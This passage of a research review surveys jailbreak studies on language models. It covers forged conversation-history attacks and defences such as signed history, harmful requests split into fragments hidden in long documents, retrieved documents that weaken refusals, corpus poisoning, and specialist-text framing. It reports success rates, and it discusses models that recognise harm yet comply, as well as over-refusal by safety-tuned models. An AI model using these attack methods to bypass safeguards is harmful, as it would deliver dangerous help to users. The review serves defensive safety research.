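Russinovich and Salem proposed two remedies. The provider could store each conversation and accept only the new message from the caller, or it could let callers keep the history but add its own signature so that it can detect any changes.

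Storing the conversation history on the provider's server stops the basic attack if the caller cannot add assistant messages. Microsoft said this was why the consumer services Copilot and ChatGPT were not susceptible. The main drawback is the cost of storing every user's conversations, though providers have since found other reasons to store them. Google advertises that doing so makes long conversations easier to manage and lowers costs by reusing text the model has already processed.

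All three of the largest American providers now offer some form of server-held history to developers, but none requires it:

- **OpenAI** stores responses for 30 days by default and keeps conversation objects for longer. In its current guide, OpenAI also still explains how to send the history by hand. Stored history does not reduce the number of input tokens that developers pay for, since the company charges for the earlier turns each time.
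- **Google** stores history by default in its newer interface, according to Google's *Interactions API*, but callers can turn this off. API Evangelist (2026), a site about programming interfaces, gives the storage period as 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. Callers can also manage the history themselves, including the model's turns, and Google continues to support its older interface.
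- **Anthropic** expects callers to send the full history by default. Anthropic is testing an alternative that keeps a conversation on its servers, but only briefly. A thread expires five minutes after the last request.

Even a conversation stored on the server can contain messages that the model never wrote, because the server records what the caller supplies. OpenAI lets a developer start a conversation with up to 20 items, which can include assistant messages. Microsoft's *Create conversation items*, the reference page for a similar interface on its Azure cloud service, lists output messages among the items that callers can add later.

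A chat page can have a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a model's chat template could type its role markers into an ordinary message to create false turns within it. This works only if the service treats the typed characters as real markers, which properly written software does not do.

### Signing the history

Signed history removes most of the need for the provider to store conversations. With each reply, the provider sends the caller a signature, a short code computed from the exact text of the conversation and a secret key. The caller returns the conversation and signature with the next message. If anyone has changed the text, the signature no longer matches and the provider can reject the request. The signature would need to cover the order of the turns as well as their wording, or an attacker could combine genuine replies from different conversations.

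This would also prevent developers from writing example replies or importing conversations, unless the provider made an exception for them. An exception available to every developer would make the attack possible again. Providers could limit the exception to trusted customers or label imported turns as unverified, but a label would help only if they also trained the model to treat those turns more cautiously.

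Providers already use related methods for a model's private reasoning. OpenAI returns it in encrypted form. In an example response from Anthropic, the reasoning is signed, but the visible answer is not. Anthropic has also removed one way to insert invented text. Its models after Claude 4.5 no longer accept a prefill, an unfinished assistant message at the end of the input that the model must continue. Callers can still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

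### Attacks that remain possible

Neither remedy stops an attacker from putting the same material in a user message. Response Attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time in that form. Many-shot jailbreaking seemed to become more effective when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Real conversations that gradually lead to harmful answers would also pass the check, since the model did write those replies.

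Safety classifiers can help here because they judge the text regardless of who wrote it. In tests of Response Attack on GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 read the whole dialogue and reduced the success rate over three attempts from 94.5% to 48.0%. OpenAI's moderation service, which read only the final message, reduced it to 53.5%. These are different classifiers, so the small gap between their results doesn't show how much reading the history helps.

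Neither remedy offers much protection for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because the user controls the software that assembles the input and can leave out the check. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into the model itself, so that it would reject any history without a valid signature. But a model running on the user's own computer would also need to sign its new replies there, so the user would have access to the signing key and could sign invented replies. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to ignore the check.

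## Harmful requests scattered through a long document

The attacks on conversation history put the harmful meaning in earlier turns, real or invented. The compositional reasoning attacks of Fu and colleagues scatter it in fragments through a long document. The attacker sends everything at once, without inventing replies, and does not reword the request if the model refuses.

The earlier method in *DrAttack* (2024) tried to get past safety training by breaking a harmful prompt into short phrases and having the model put them back together. Fu and colleagues were more interested in whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests that it reads also refuses those it has to infer.

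### How a request becomes fragments

Call the harmful request h. In the ordinary case, the attacker sends h itself. In a compositional attack, the attacker replaces it with fragments f₁ to fₙ, inserts them into a text H and adds a neutral final question q. The model then receives

[H(f₁, …, fₙ); q]

Neither the question nor any single fragment states h, but the attacker chooses the fragments so that together they imply it.

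Fu and colleagues used three ways of dividing a request. Suppose that the aim is harmless, such as explaining how to make yoghurt at home:

- **Two complementary parts** (f₁ + f₂ → h). One sentence lists milk, a live culture and a jar. Another, many pages away, describes warming, stirring and waiting. The model only has to put them side by side.
- **A chain** (f₁ → f₂ → f₃ → h). The first sentence describes heating milk and letting it cool. The second adds a culture to the cooled milk, and the third keeps that mixture warm overnight. Each later sentence depends on the one before it.
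- **A missing link** (f₁ + f₂ → z, then z + f₃ + f₄ → h). One sentence mentions bacteria that feed on the sugar in milk, and another mentions the acid they produce, which thickens it. Together they imply fermentation (z), which the text never names. The model has to supply that idea before it can use the last two sentences, which give a temperature and a source of bacteria.

In the control condition, the whole request appears word for word in one place in the text, so the model has to find it but not assemble it. The final question is the same in all four conditions.

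The researchers took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite write the fragments. They tested each request in all four conditions and at three lengths. At "0k" the model received only the fragments and the question. At 16k and 64k, the researchers scattered the fragments at random through about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books. That makes 1,200 inputs for each of the 15 models.

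A model that had not written the fragments checked all 300 sets. It found no single fragment that contained the full request, and judged that the request could be recovered from 295 of the sets. Leaving out the other five changed the results for two models by about two percentage points at most. But in 161 sets, at least one fragment hinted at harm. These hints gave the models an extra reason to refuse, so an attack with cleaner fragments might work better. They also mean that the study is not a test of fragments that all look innocent.

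### How the responses were scored

The main measure was the safety ratio, the share of responses that the judge did not count as fulfilling the harmful request. The judge, again Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, compared each response with the original request, and only the top score of 5 counted as unsafe.

This threshold is lenient. The safety ratio counts a response that scores 4 as safe, although that score means the response contains clearly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b covered most of the stages of a computer attack, with a disclaimer about responsible use, and scored 4. The ratio also counts confused or irrelevant answers as safe, so it is not the same as a refusal rate.

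Two other judge models gave the same scores as the first about 96% of the time on responses from four of the tested models, which reduces the concern about relying on one judge. However, all three judges could share the same mistakes, and no human checked the scores.

### Results for 15 models

When the requests were explicit, the average safety ratio was 100% at 0k, 96% at 16k and 95% at 64k. When the models had to assemble the same requests, the ratios were 55%, 43% and 42%.

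Most of the gap therefore existed before the researchers added any filler. The first 16,000 tokens of filler widened it by about 12 percentage points, but quadrupling the length made almost no further difference on average. The three structures also gave similar results (45%, 41% and 40% at 64k). Because they differ in both the number of fragments and the reasoning they require, the small differences between them cannot be attributed to harder reasoning alone.

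The table gives safety ratios in per cent at 0k, 16k and 64k for some of the models, averaged over the three structures for assembled requests.

| Model | Explicit request | Assembled request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85 / 71 / 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 74 / 71 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 / 100 / 100 | 44 / 64 / 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 81 / 60 / 52 |
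| gpt-oss-120b | 100 / 99 / 98 | 91 / 58 / 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 96 / 96 | 35 / 15 / 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 72 / 55 | 27 / 5 / 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 / 96 / 95 | 55 / 43 / 42 |

Across all structures and lengths, GPT-5.2 scored at least 67%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored at most 33% and dropped to 2% on two of the three structures at 64k. Gemini 3 Flash also failed on nearly half of the explicit requests at that length, so piecing together scattered requests was not its only problem. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

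Some models scored higher on safety as the text grew longer. Qwen3-next improved from 57% to 69% on requests in two parts and from 29% to 64% on those with a missing link. On chains, it rose to 64% at 16k but fell back to 48% at 64k. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved too, but only from an average of 8% to 22%. These gains could reflect better judgement, or the models may have lost track of some fragments. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models working as agents and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew. It raised the possibility that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

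The gap holds beyond those 100 requests. Fu and colleagues ran three models on all 520 requests in AdvBench. The average share of safe responses to assembled requests fell from 80.6% at 0k to 47.3% at 64k, while the average for explicit ones stayed above 97%. Two models showed a similar gap on requests from HarmBench, another collection. The gap also appeared in all seven categories of harm. On assembled requests, models did worst on cybercrime (32.6% safe) and best on harassment (62.0%).

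### Understanding the request but not refusing it

A model that failed to combine the fragments would look safer in this test because it could not earn the judge's top score. The unsafe responses therefore come from models that combined the fragments well enough to help. It is less clear how often the safe responses come from confusion, or whether the task is harder for models in long texts.

To check this, the researchers wrote harmless aims on similar subjects, split them in the same ways and scored whether the model worked them out. Gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out the aim 95% to 100% of the time on all three structures and at every length. With harmful aims at 64k, these models had safety ratios between 2% and 53%. Poor comprehension therefore doesn't explain the decline in safety with length, at least for these models. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which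 suggests a fairly small sample, but sample size is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

The location of the fragments made little difference either, with safety for gpt-oss-120b about the same in all four parts of the text. Models often have more trouble retrieving facts from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end, but if that were the cause here, safety should have varied with position.

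Spreading the fragments out made gpt-oss-120b less safe. In texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, it was safe 86.1% of the time when the fragments were next to each other and 68.0% when they were spread out. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 73.8% and 72.3%. Only the placement changed, so it caused the larger model's drop, but it is unclear from the experiment which step went wrong.

### Fragments that contain part of the answer

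The headline figures compare explicit requests with assembled ones, but the conditions also differ in how much harmful material the attacker provides. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had instructions to split up the harmful answer as well as the request, and the published fragments contain technical details. In the control condition, the target model gets only the request and has to supply the answer, while in the other conditions it gets much of the answer and has to organise and extend it.

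Consistent with this, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate on harmless aims at 64k when the request was explicit (75%) than when it was in fragments (95% to 100%), although finding one complete request ought to be easier. The fragments probably helped by supplying content. Given this lower accuracy, some of the model's 99% safety ratio for explicit requests at that length may reflect a failure to find the request.

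Supplying part of an answer can weaken refusal on its own. In Response Attack, planting a mildly harmful answer in the conversation raised the success rate considerably. A fairer control would give the model the same facts together with an explicit request. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 44-point gap at 0k comes from splitting up the request.

Other evidence suggests that splitting contributes something. Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, split up only the wording of requests, in short prompts with no filler and no part of the answer. They then compared the probability that a model would begin with a typical refusal or a typical acceptance:

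D = log P(refusal opening) − log P(acceptance opening)

A high D means the model is more likely to refuse. D is about 4.6 when a refusal opening is 100 times as probable as an acceptance, and zero when the two are equally probable. On 100 requests to models including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B, D was consistently lower for the split version, even though its meaning was trivial to work out.

Since the researchers changed the prompt and measured the result, this is evidence that the prompts as a whole caused the effect. It is less certain that the splitting alone was responsible. The example in the paper also tells the model how to open its reply, which lowers refusal by itself, and the measured prompts may have included the same instruction. The measure also covers only the first few words of the reply, and a model can begin agreeably and still refuse.

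### More reasoning helps

Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer. With the gpt-oss models, the user can set the amount to low, medium or high. Fu and colleagues varied this setting and left the inputs unchanged. On assembled requests at 64k, gpt-oss-120b was safe 12% of the time with low effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. At 0k the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%, so extra reasoning helped most when the text was long. (The low-effort figures must contain a small error, since they are too high to fit the 27.0% average that the paper gives for all three lengths.)

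More reasoning therefore causes safer responses in this model, but the evidence on why is observational. The researchers sorted 900 responses from gpt-oss-20b at 16k by what their reasoning contained. With low effort, only 7% were safe. In 72.7%, the reasoning put the fragments together but never identified the aim as harmful, and in 20.3%, the model noticed a risk but answered anyway, with a warning. With high effort, 76% were safe, and the two failures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

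In the published examples of this change, the low-effort reasoning is a few lines about how to lay out the answer. With high effort, the model starts the same way and plans the harmful answer in some detail, but then checks whether policy allows it and refuses. A few chosen examples cannot show how typical this is. In tests of four other reasoning models, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that once the reasoning became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

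These results support the simplest explanation, that the model does not detect the harm. The categories come from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found nearly the opposite. The study tested reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses analysed, the model's reasoning identified the risk but then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. The most common justification was that adding a warning was enough.

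The most likely reason for the difference is the type of request. A WildJailbreak prompt may be disguised, but one message contains the whole harmful aim. In an assembled request, no single message does, so the model can use each fact without stating their combined purpose. But the two studies also used different models, and in gpt-oss-20b the share of failures due to unrecognised harm fell from about 78% with low reasoning effort to 57% with high.

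Fu and colleagues suggest a more specific version of this explanation. Working out the aim and judging it may draw on the same limited amount of reasoning, so a model that can do only a little reasoning uses it all on the first task. With low effort, gpt-oss-120b generally did worse on the structures that required more inference, and extra effort improved its results most on those same structures. Both results would be expected if reasoning were limited in this way, but the researchers could test this only on the two gpt-oss models.

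Longer reasoning does not always make a model safer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined defences that change how a model reasons when it answers, without retraining it. They either had little effect or reduced harmful answers but also increased refusals of harmless requests.

### Telling the model to check

Fu and colleagues' most informative experiment may be a simple one in the appendix, in which they added a system prompt asking the model to consider, before answering, whether the combined information could be harmful. Averaged over the assembled conditions, the safety ratio rose from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b, from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1.

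GPT-4.1 does not produce separate reasoning before it answers, so a larger reasoning budget cannot explain its improvement. It could evidently recognise many of these aims as harmful, but did not check for them without the instruction. This suggests that the limited budget is not a complete explanation, and it supports unrecognised harm as a cause. Like the effort experiment, this test is an intervention, so it shows that the instruction caused the improvement, even if the mechanism has to be inferred.

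The defensive prompt moderately increased outright refusals of harmless but sensitive questions in two models. On a set of 100 such questions, refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around the prompt, and an attacker who uses the model through its programming interface could leave the prompt out.

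### Safety tuning for reasoning models

Developers can also try to build the check into the model. Fu and colleagues tested two published methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to respond to harmful prompts by opening its reasoning with a fixed eight-token phrase about putting safety first. The training leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about four minutes and reduced its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a standard set of explicit requests, from 49.2% to 10.4%.

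*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model how to reason about harmful requests. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each of about 41,000 harmful requests with the help of a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the best examples. Training on these raised the same model's average safety rate on four tests from 45.4% to 93.3%.

Neither method did as well on assembled requests. The table gives Fu and colleagues' results as percentages. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound as if they might be harmful.

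| Model | Safety ratio, explicit | Safety ratio, assembled | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

With either method, the model gave no unsafe responses to explicit requests, but 18% of its responses to assembled requests were still unsafe with SafePATH, and 45% with STAR-1. Mismatched generalisation would predict the STAR-1 result, since STAR-1's training requests were explicit.

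The improvement is also weaker evidence of better understanding than it appears, because a model that refuses about two in five harmless prompts, as the tuned models did, will refuse some harmful ones without understanding them any better. Wang and colleagues had noticed this over-refusal. When they added 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 31.1% to 21.9% on average for two models, and the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Fu and colleagues don't say whether the version of STAR-1 they tested included this addition, so its effect on assembled requests is unknown.

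SafePATH's lead over STAR-1 is surprising because STAR-1 was safer on average at all three sizes of Qwen3 when Mao and colleagues compared them on requests and jailbreaks contained in single prompts. On Qwen3 8B, 16.2% of attempts succeeded against STAR-1 and 24.9% against SafePATH. A general reminder to think about safety may carry over to unfamiliar forms of request better than examples of reasoning about explicit requests, which would fit the success of the system prompt. But the base models were different, and SafePATH's higher over-refusal could account for part of its lead.

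### Attention moving away from the unsafe part

Another explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In each attention head, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Adding text therefore tends to leave less weight for any particular passage.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, compared the weight on a harmful request before and after an attacker added other text:

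attention rate = weight on the request with the added text ÷ weight on the request alone

The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts it over many steps until the model complies. On Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. Two other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, produced the same pattern. When the researchers replaced part of the attacker's text with a meaningless placeholder, attention to the request recovered and the attacks worked less often.

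These measurements are correlational: the added text changes both the attention and the response, so the fall in attention might be a side effect. To test whether it mattered, Hu and colleagues changed the attention calculation to concentrate the weights on fewer tokens. Of a set of prompts that had worked before, an average of 51% still worked, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 9B to 75% on Mistral 7B. This result is ambiguous because, as the researchers point out, the weights may concentrate on the attacker's text, in which case the model misses the harmful request and gives a harmless answer.

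Later experiments give mixed support. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), text wrapped around a harmful request drew attention away from it by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so total attention did not explain compliance. Switching off certain attention heads did reduce compliance, so some heads help cause it. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) identified heads whose attention to the harmful intent fell as the model's reasoning grew longer. Switching off these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than switching off random ones.

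These findings may not extend far to scattered fragments. Every attack that Hu and colleagues tested kept the harmful request in one piece, so the model's attention could shift away from an unsafe passage. A request assembled from fragments has no such passage. The effects of length on many models and of spacing on gpt-oss-120b are consistent with attention being spread more thinly. But models used the fragments accurately at 64k, which they could not have done if they were ignoring them, and the largest part of the gap appeared with no filler. Attention may contribute to the decline with length, but it cannot be the main explanation.

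The filler experiments also cannot separate two possible effects of length, because extra text both reduces the fragments' share of the input and makes the input longer. *LongGuard* (2026) proposes paired tests to separate these effects in safety classifiers, and the same design would work for refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps

A model can classify a request as harmful and still not refuse it. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), several reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of a set of harmful requests as unsafe when asked to classify them. When they received the same requests as ordinary prompts, the attack success rate was 60% to 95%.

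The two steps also show up separately in the model's activations. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both the refusal direction, which Li and colleagues had also used to study conversations, and a second pattern of activations that marks a prompt as harmful. The two were largely independent in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Rewording the request did the reverse, and disguising it as code suppressed both.

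The harm signal returned when the model began to write a harmful answer, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the third, but the model usually kept writing. Something similar might happen with requests scattered through a document, since their aim may become clear only as the model writes its answer. This is speculation, because Chua and colleagues did not test such requests.

They also trained models to link the two signals. For harmful prompts, the training penalises the model by

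max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

so the penalty disappears only when both signals reach a chosen level m. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the response, in case the harm becomes apparent only there. The training reduced the average success rate of four attacks to a little over a fifth of its original level on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without increasing over-refusal. This is better evidence than the measurements alone, although the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which would have helped by themselves.

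Two smaller studies offer similar evidence. In *SafeDepth* (2026), skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in six cases, even though an earlier layer contained a clear signal of harm. This evidence is causal but comes from very few examples. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found separate signals for harm and refusal in a model from the gpt-oss family, which Fu and colleagues studied most closely. The evidence for that model is only correlational.

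A monitor can also miss a harm signal that appears too late. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reads a model's activations during prompt processing, before the model writes anything. It worked on a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, but it would miss a request whose harm becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning.

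## Retrieved documents that weaken refusals

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker wrote the harmful fragments and hid them in a long document. Documents that nobody has tampered with can also make a model less likely to refuse. Many applications now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. RAG supplies current information and sources to cite.

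An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieved documents weaken refusals, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. They asked each question on its own, then again with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The search method ranked paragraphs mainly by the words they shared with the question. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to assess the answers.

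Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% (about 17 answers) to 9.2% (more than 500), and the number of harm categories in which they occurred rose from seven to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest model, at about 1%. The documents may not account for the whole increase, because only the prompts with retrieval included an instruction to answer from documents.

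### Safe models, safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues examined three possible causes: the model's own safety, the safety of the documents and the model's skill at using them. The model's own safety mattered a great deal. Models that were safer without documents were mostly safer with them, and many questions that drew unsafe answers without retrieval also drew them with it.

Unsafe documents mattered too, but they were rare. Two judge models both classified the set of five paragraphs as containing harmful material for only 5.3% of the questions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models.

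| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

The overall rate for a model is

P(unsafe answer) = P(safe documents) × P(unsafe answer | safe documents) + P(unsafe documents) × P(unsafe answer | unsafe documents)

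For Llama 3 8B, this is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 7.5% + 1.7%, so more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers occurred with safe documents. The last two columns cover different questions, and those that retrieved harmful material were mostly about malware, so the gap between the columns is not purely an effect of the documents.

The researchers read a sample of unsafe answers based on safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used an article about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

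An and colleagues suspect that the task itself weakens refusals, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. In RAG, the model has to summarise relevant sources, and once it has started, it may draw on all its stored knowledge to be helpful. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more documents generally led to more unsafe answers.

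Oddly, Gemma 7B appeared slightly safer with safe documents than with none, partly because it was bad at using documents. Given 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs provided, it refused 22.2% of them, often because it wrongly concluded that the information was missing. No other model refused more than 4.7% of them.

Sticking to the documents did not protect a model either. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.3% of the harmless questions correctly when given random paragraphs instead of relevant ones, so it seldom fell back on its own knowledge in that test. Yet it was one of the models that retrieval affected most.

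Retrieval can also hinder attackers. An and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts on Llama 3 8B without documents, and these mostly failed once the researchers added documents. Prompts optimised with documents worked better, but they also changed which paragraphs the search returned, which made them less reliable.

### Separating the answer from the topic

These results leave it unclear what it is about the added documents that weakens refusals. It could be the harmful information in a few of them, their subject or just the extra text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these possibilities by choosing the documents themselves instead of relying on a search. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them in four conditions:

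- **No documents.** This gives the model's ordinary behaviour.
- **A document containing the answer.** Comparing this with related documents isolates the effect of having the harmful information available.
- **Related documents without the answer.** Comparing these with random documents isolates the effect of the subject.
- **Random safe documents.** Comparing these with no documents shows the effect of a longer input and of having to work from documents at all.

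The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Because a correct answer is not always harmful, three safety classifiers also judged each response by majority vote. Their verdicts followed a similar pattern, with every model least safe when the answer was present and safest with random documents. Length alone therefore does not explain the problem.

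With related documents, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 returned roughly to their ordinary rate of unsafe responses or fell below it. Phi-4 was slightly less safe than without documents, and Qwen2.5 was clearly less safe. In one example, Qwen2.5 responded that the documents did not contain the information, then gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge. With random documents, its response ended after the same statement.

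This confirms that retrieval can undo a refusal and that safe documents can sometimes be enough, but suggests that the effect of safe documents is less general than An and colleagues found. The type of question may be part of the reason. Many questions in RAG-Safety-Bench ask for details from one article, which a small model may be unable to give without that article. An and colleagues took their questions from general collections of harmful requests, which a model can more often answer using only what it learned in training.

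The benchmark also shows an exception to the finding that a safe model remains safe with retrieval. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 were the two safest models with and without documents, but Qwen2.5 went from third safest without documents to least safe when it had related documents or the answer itself.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the models that were best at using documents to answer harmless questions to also give the most harmful answers. They found the reverse, a correlation of −0.70, but five models are too few to establish a trend. All five answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the information, so incompetence of the kind seen in Gemma 7B does not explain why they refused when the answer was available.

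A refusal did not necessarily reflect caution. The researchers distinguished refusals where the model was unwilling to help from those where it reported finding nothing relevant. The second kind became more common with related documents and more common still with random ones. A model that declines only because it lacks information offers no protection once someone supplies that information.

### Pages that warn against the harm

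The subject of a retrieved document can influence refusals more than its message does. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, ranging from pages that warned against the behaviour to pages that enabled it. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered the request. A judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

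The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with the most enabling pages. Pages that opposed the behaviour still raised it to 2.25, while pages on unrelated subjects did not raise it (1.72). The harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page, which suggests that the page prompted the model to use information from its training. Masking subject-specific words in the page restored refusals, although the page still read as a warning.

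Three of these models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, with consistent results. Warning pages clearly affected Qwen2.5 7B but had no reliable effect on Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. Related but harmless text therefore seems to weaken refusals only in some models, probably because of how their developers trained them.

In an earlier study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues concluded that retrieval weakened refusals largely regardless of the content retrieved. Gemma 3 4B refused 88% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with web search. More accurate retrieval made little difference to safety. The newer results show that content does matter, but they don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues varied how well and how widely the system searched, and the documents presumably stayed on the subject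 of the request.

The timing of the harmful request also contributed. The average score was 2.66 when the models received the request and fetched the page in the same turn, and 2.44 when they fetched the page on a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues think a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

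Warning pages had a much smaller effect on commercial models. The effect was less than 0.1 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and between 0.2 and 0.6 points on two Gemini Flash models and DeepSeek-V3. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

Training can reduce the problem. *SafeSearch* (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewarded small search agents for safe, useful answers and penalised unsafe search queries. Harmful outputs fell by more than 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, while the accuracy of ordinary answers stayed about the same. The tests used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they may understate the difficulty of searching the open web.

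### Deliberately poisoned collections

An attacker can also plant documents in a collection, which is known as corpus poisoning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes how a planted document that resembles the user's question can rank among the top results and push out legitimate evidence. *ShieldRAG* (2026) points out that the attack works only if the search selects the document and the model then relies on it. Collections that accept outside contributions with little checking are the most exposed.

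Most of this research concerns poisoning by attackers who want users to receive false answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection and from backdoor attacks, which work only when a particular trigger is present. In all three, the victim is usually the user. A user attempting a jailbreak does not need to poison a shared collection if they can attach files or choose which pages the model reads. The answer-present condition in RAG-Safety-Bench gives some idea of what either kind of attacker could achieve with a document that contains harmful information.

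### Specialist material and apparent legitimacy

Documents can also make a request look professional. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began with a small experiment on Llama 4 Scout, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave each model the abstract of a research paper, discussed it briefly and then made one of eight harmful requests. The answers were generally more harmful when the paper came from the same field as the request. One paper, from a field that routinely discusses many kinds of harm, worked about as well across all eight requests as the papers from matching fields.

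The full attack opens with a longer extract from a specialist text, followed by about two turns of harmless discussion. An attacking model then presents the harmful request as part of that discussion. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 100% on six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. X-Teaming, the best of the older attacks in the comparison, succeeded 69.9% of the time on average.

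Repeated attempts account for some of this success. The attacker could restart several times and try eight wordings per attempt, for nearly 100 versions of one request. With a single wording per attempt, the success rate fell from 93% to 54% on GPT-5.2 but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main experiment had no version without the specialist text, so it does not show how much that text raised the success rate beyond what the conversation and repeated attempts achieved.

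The measured success rates also depend on how answers are scored. On 20 requests per model, human judges counted 65% of attacks on GPT-5 and 85% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as successful, while judge models counted 85% to 95% for GPT-5 and 90% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hung and colleagues therefore extracted the harmful claims from each answer before scoring it in the main tests. This lowered one judge model's rate for GPT-5 from 90% to 70%, but they acknowledge that claims taken out of context can look more harmful than they were.

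The researchers measured attention to sensitive words in Qwen3 8B on 20 requests. Attention to those words stayed high when the specialist discussion came before an unchanged request, but fell substantially when the request was reworded to fit the discussion. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the finding on random documents that length is not the main cause, and with ICON's premise that a request is more effective when it fits its surroundings.

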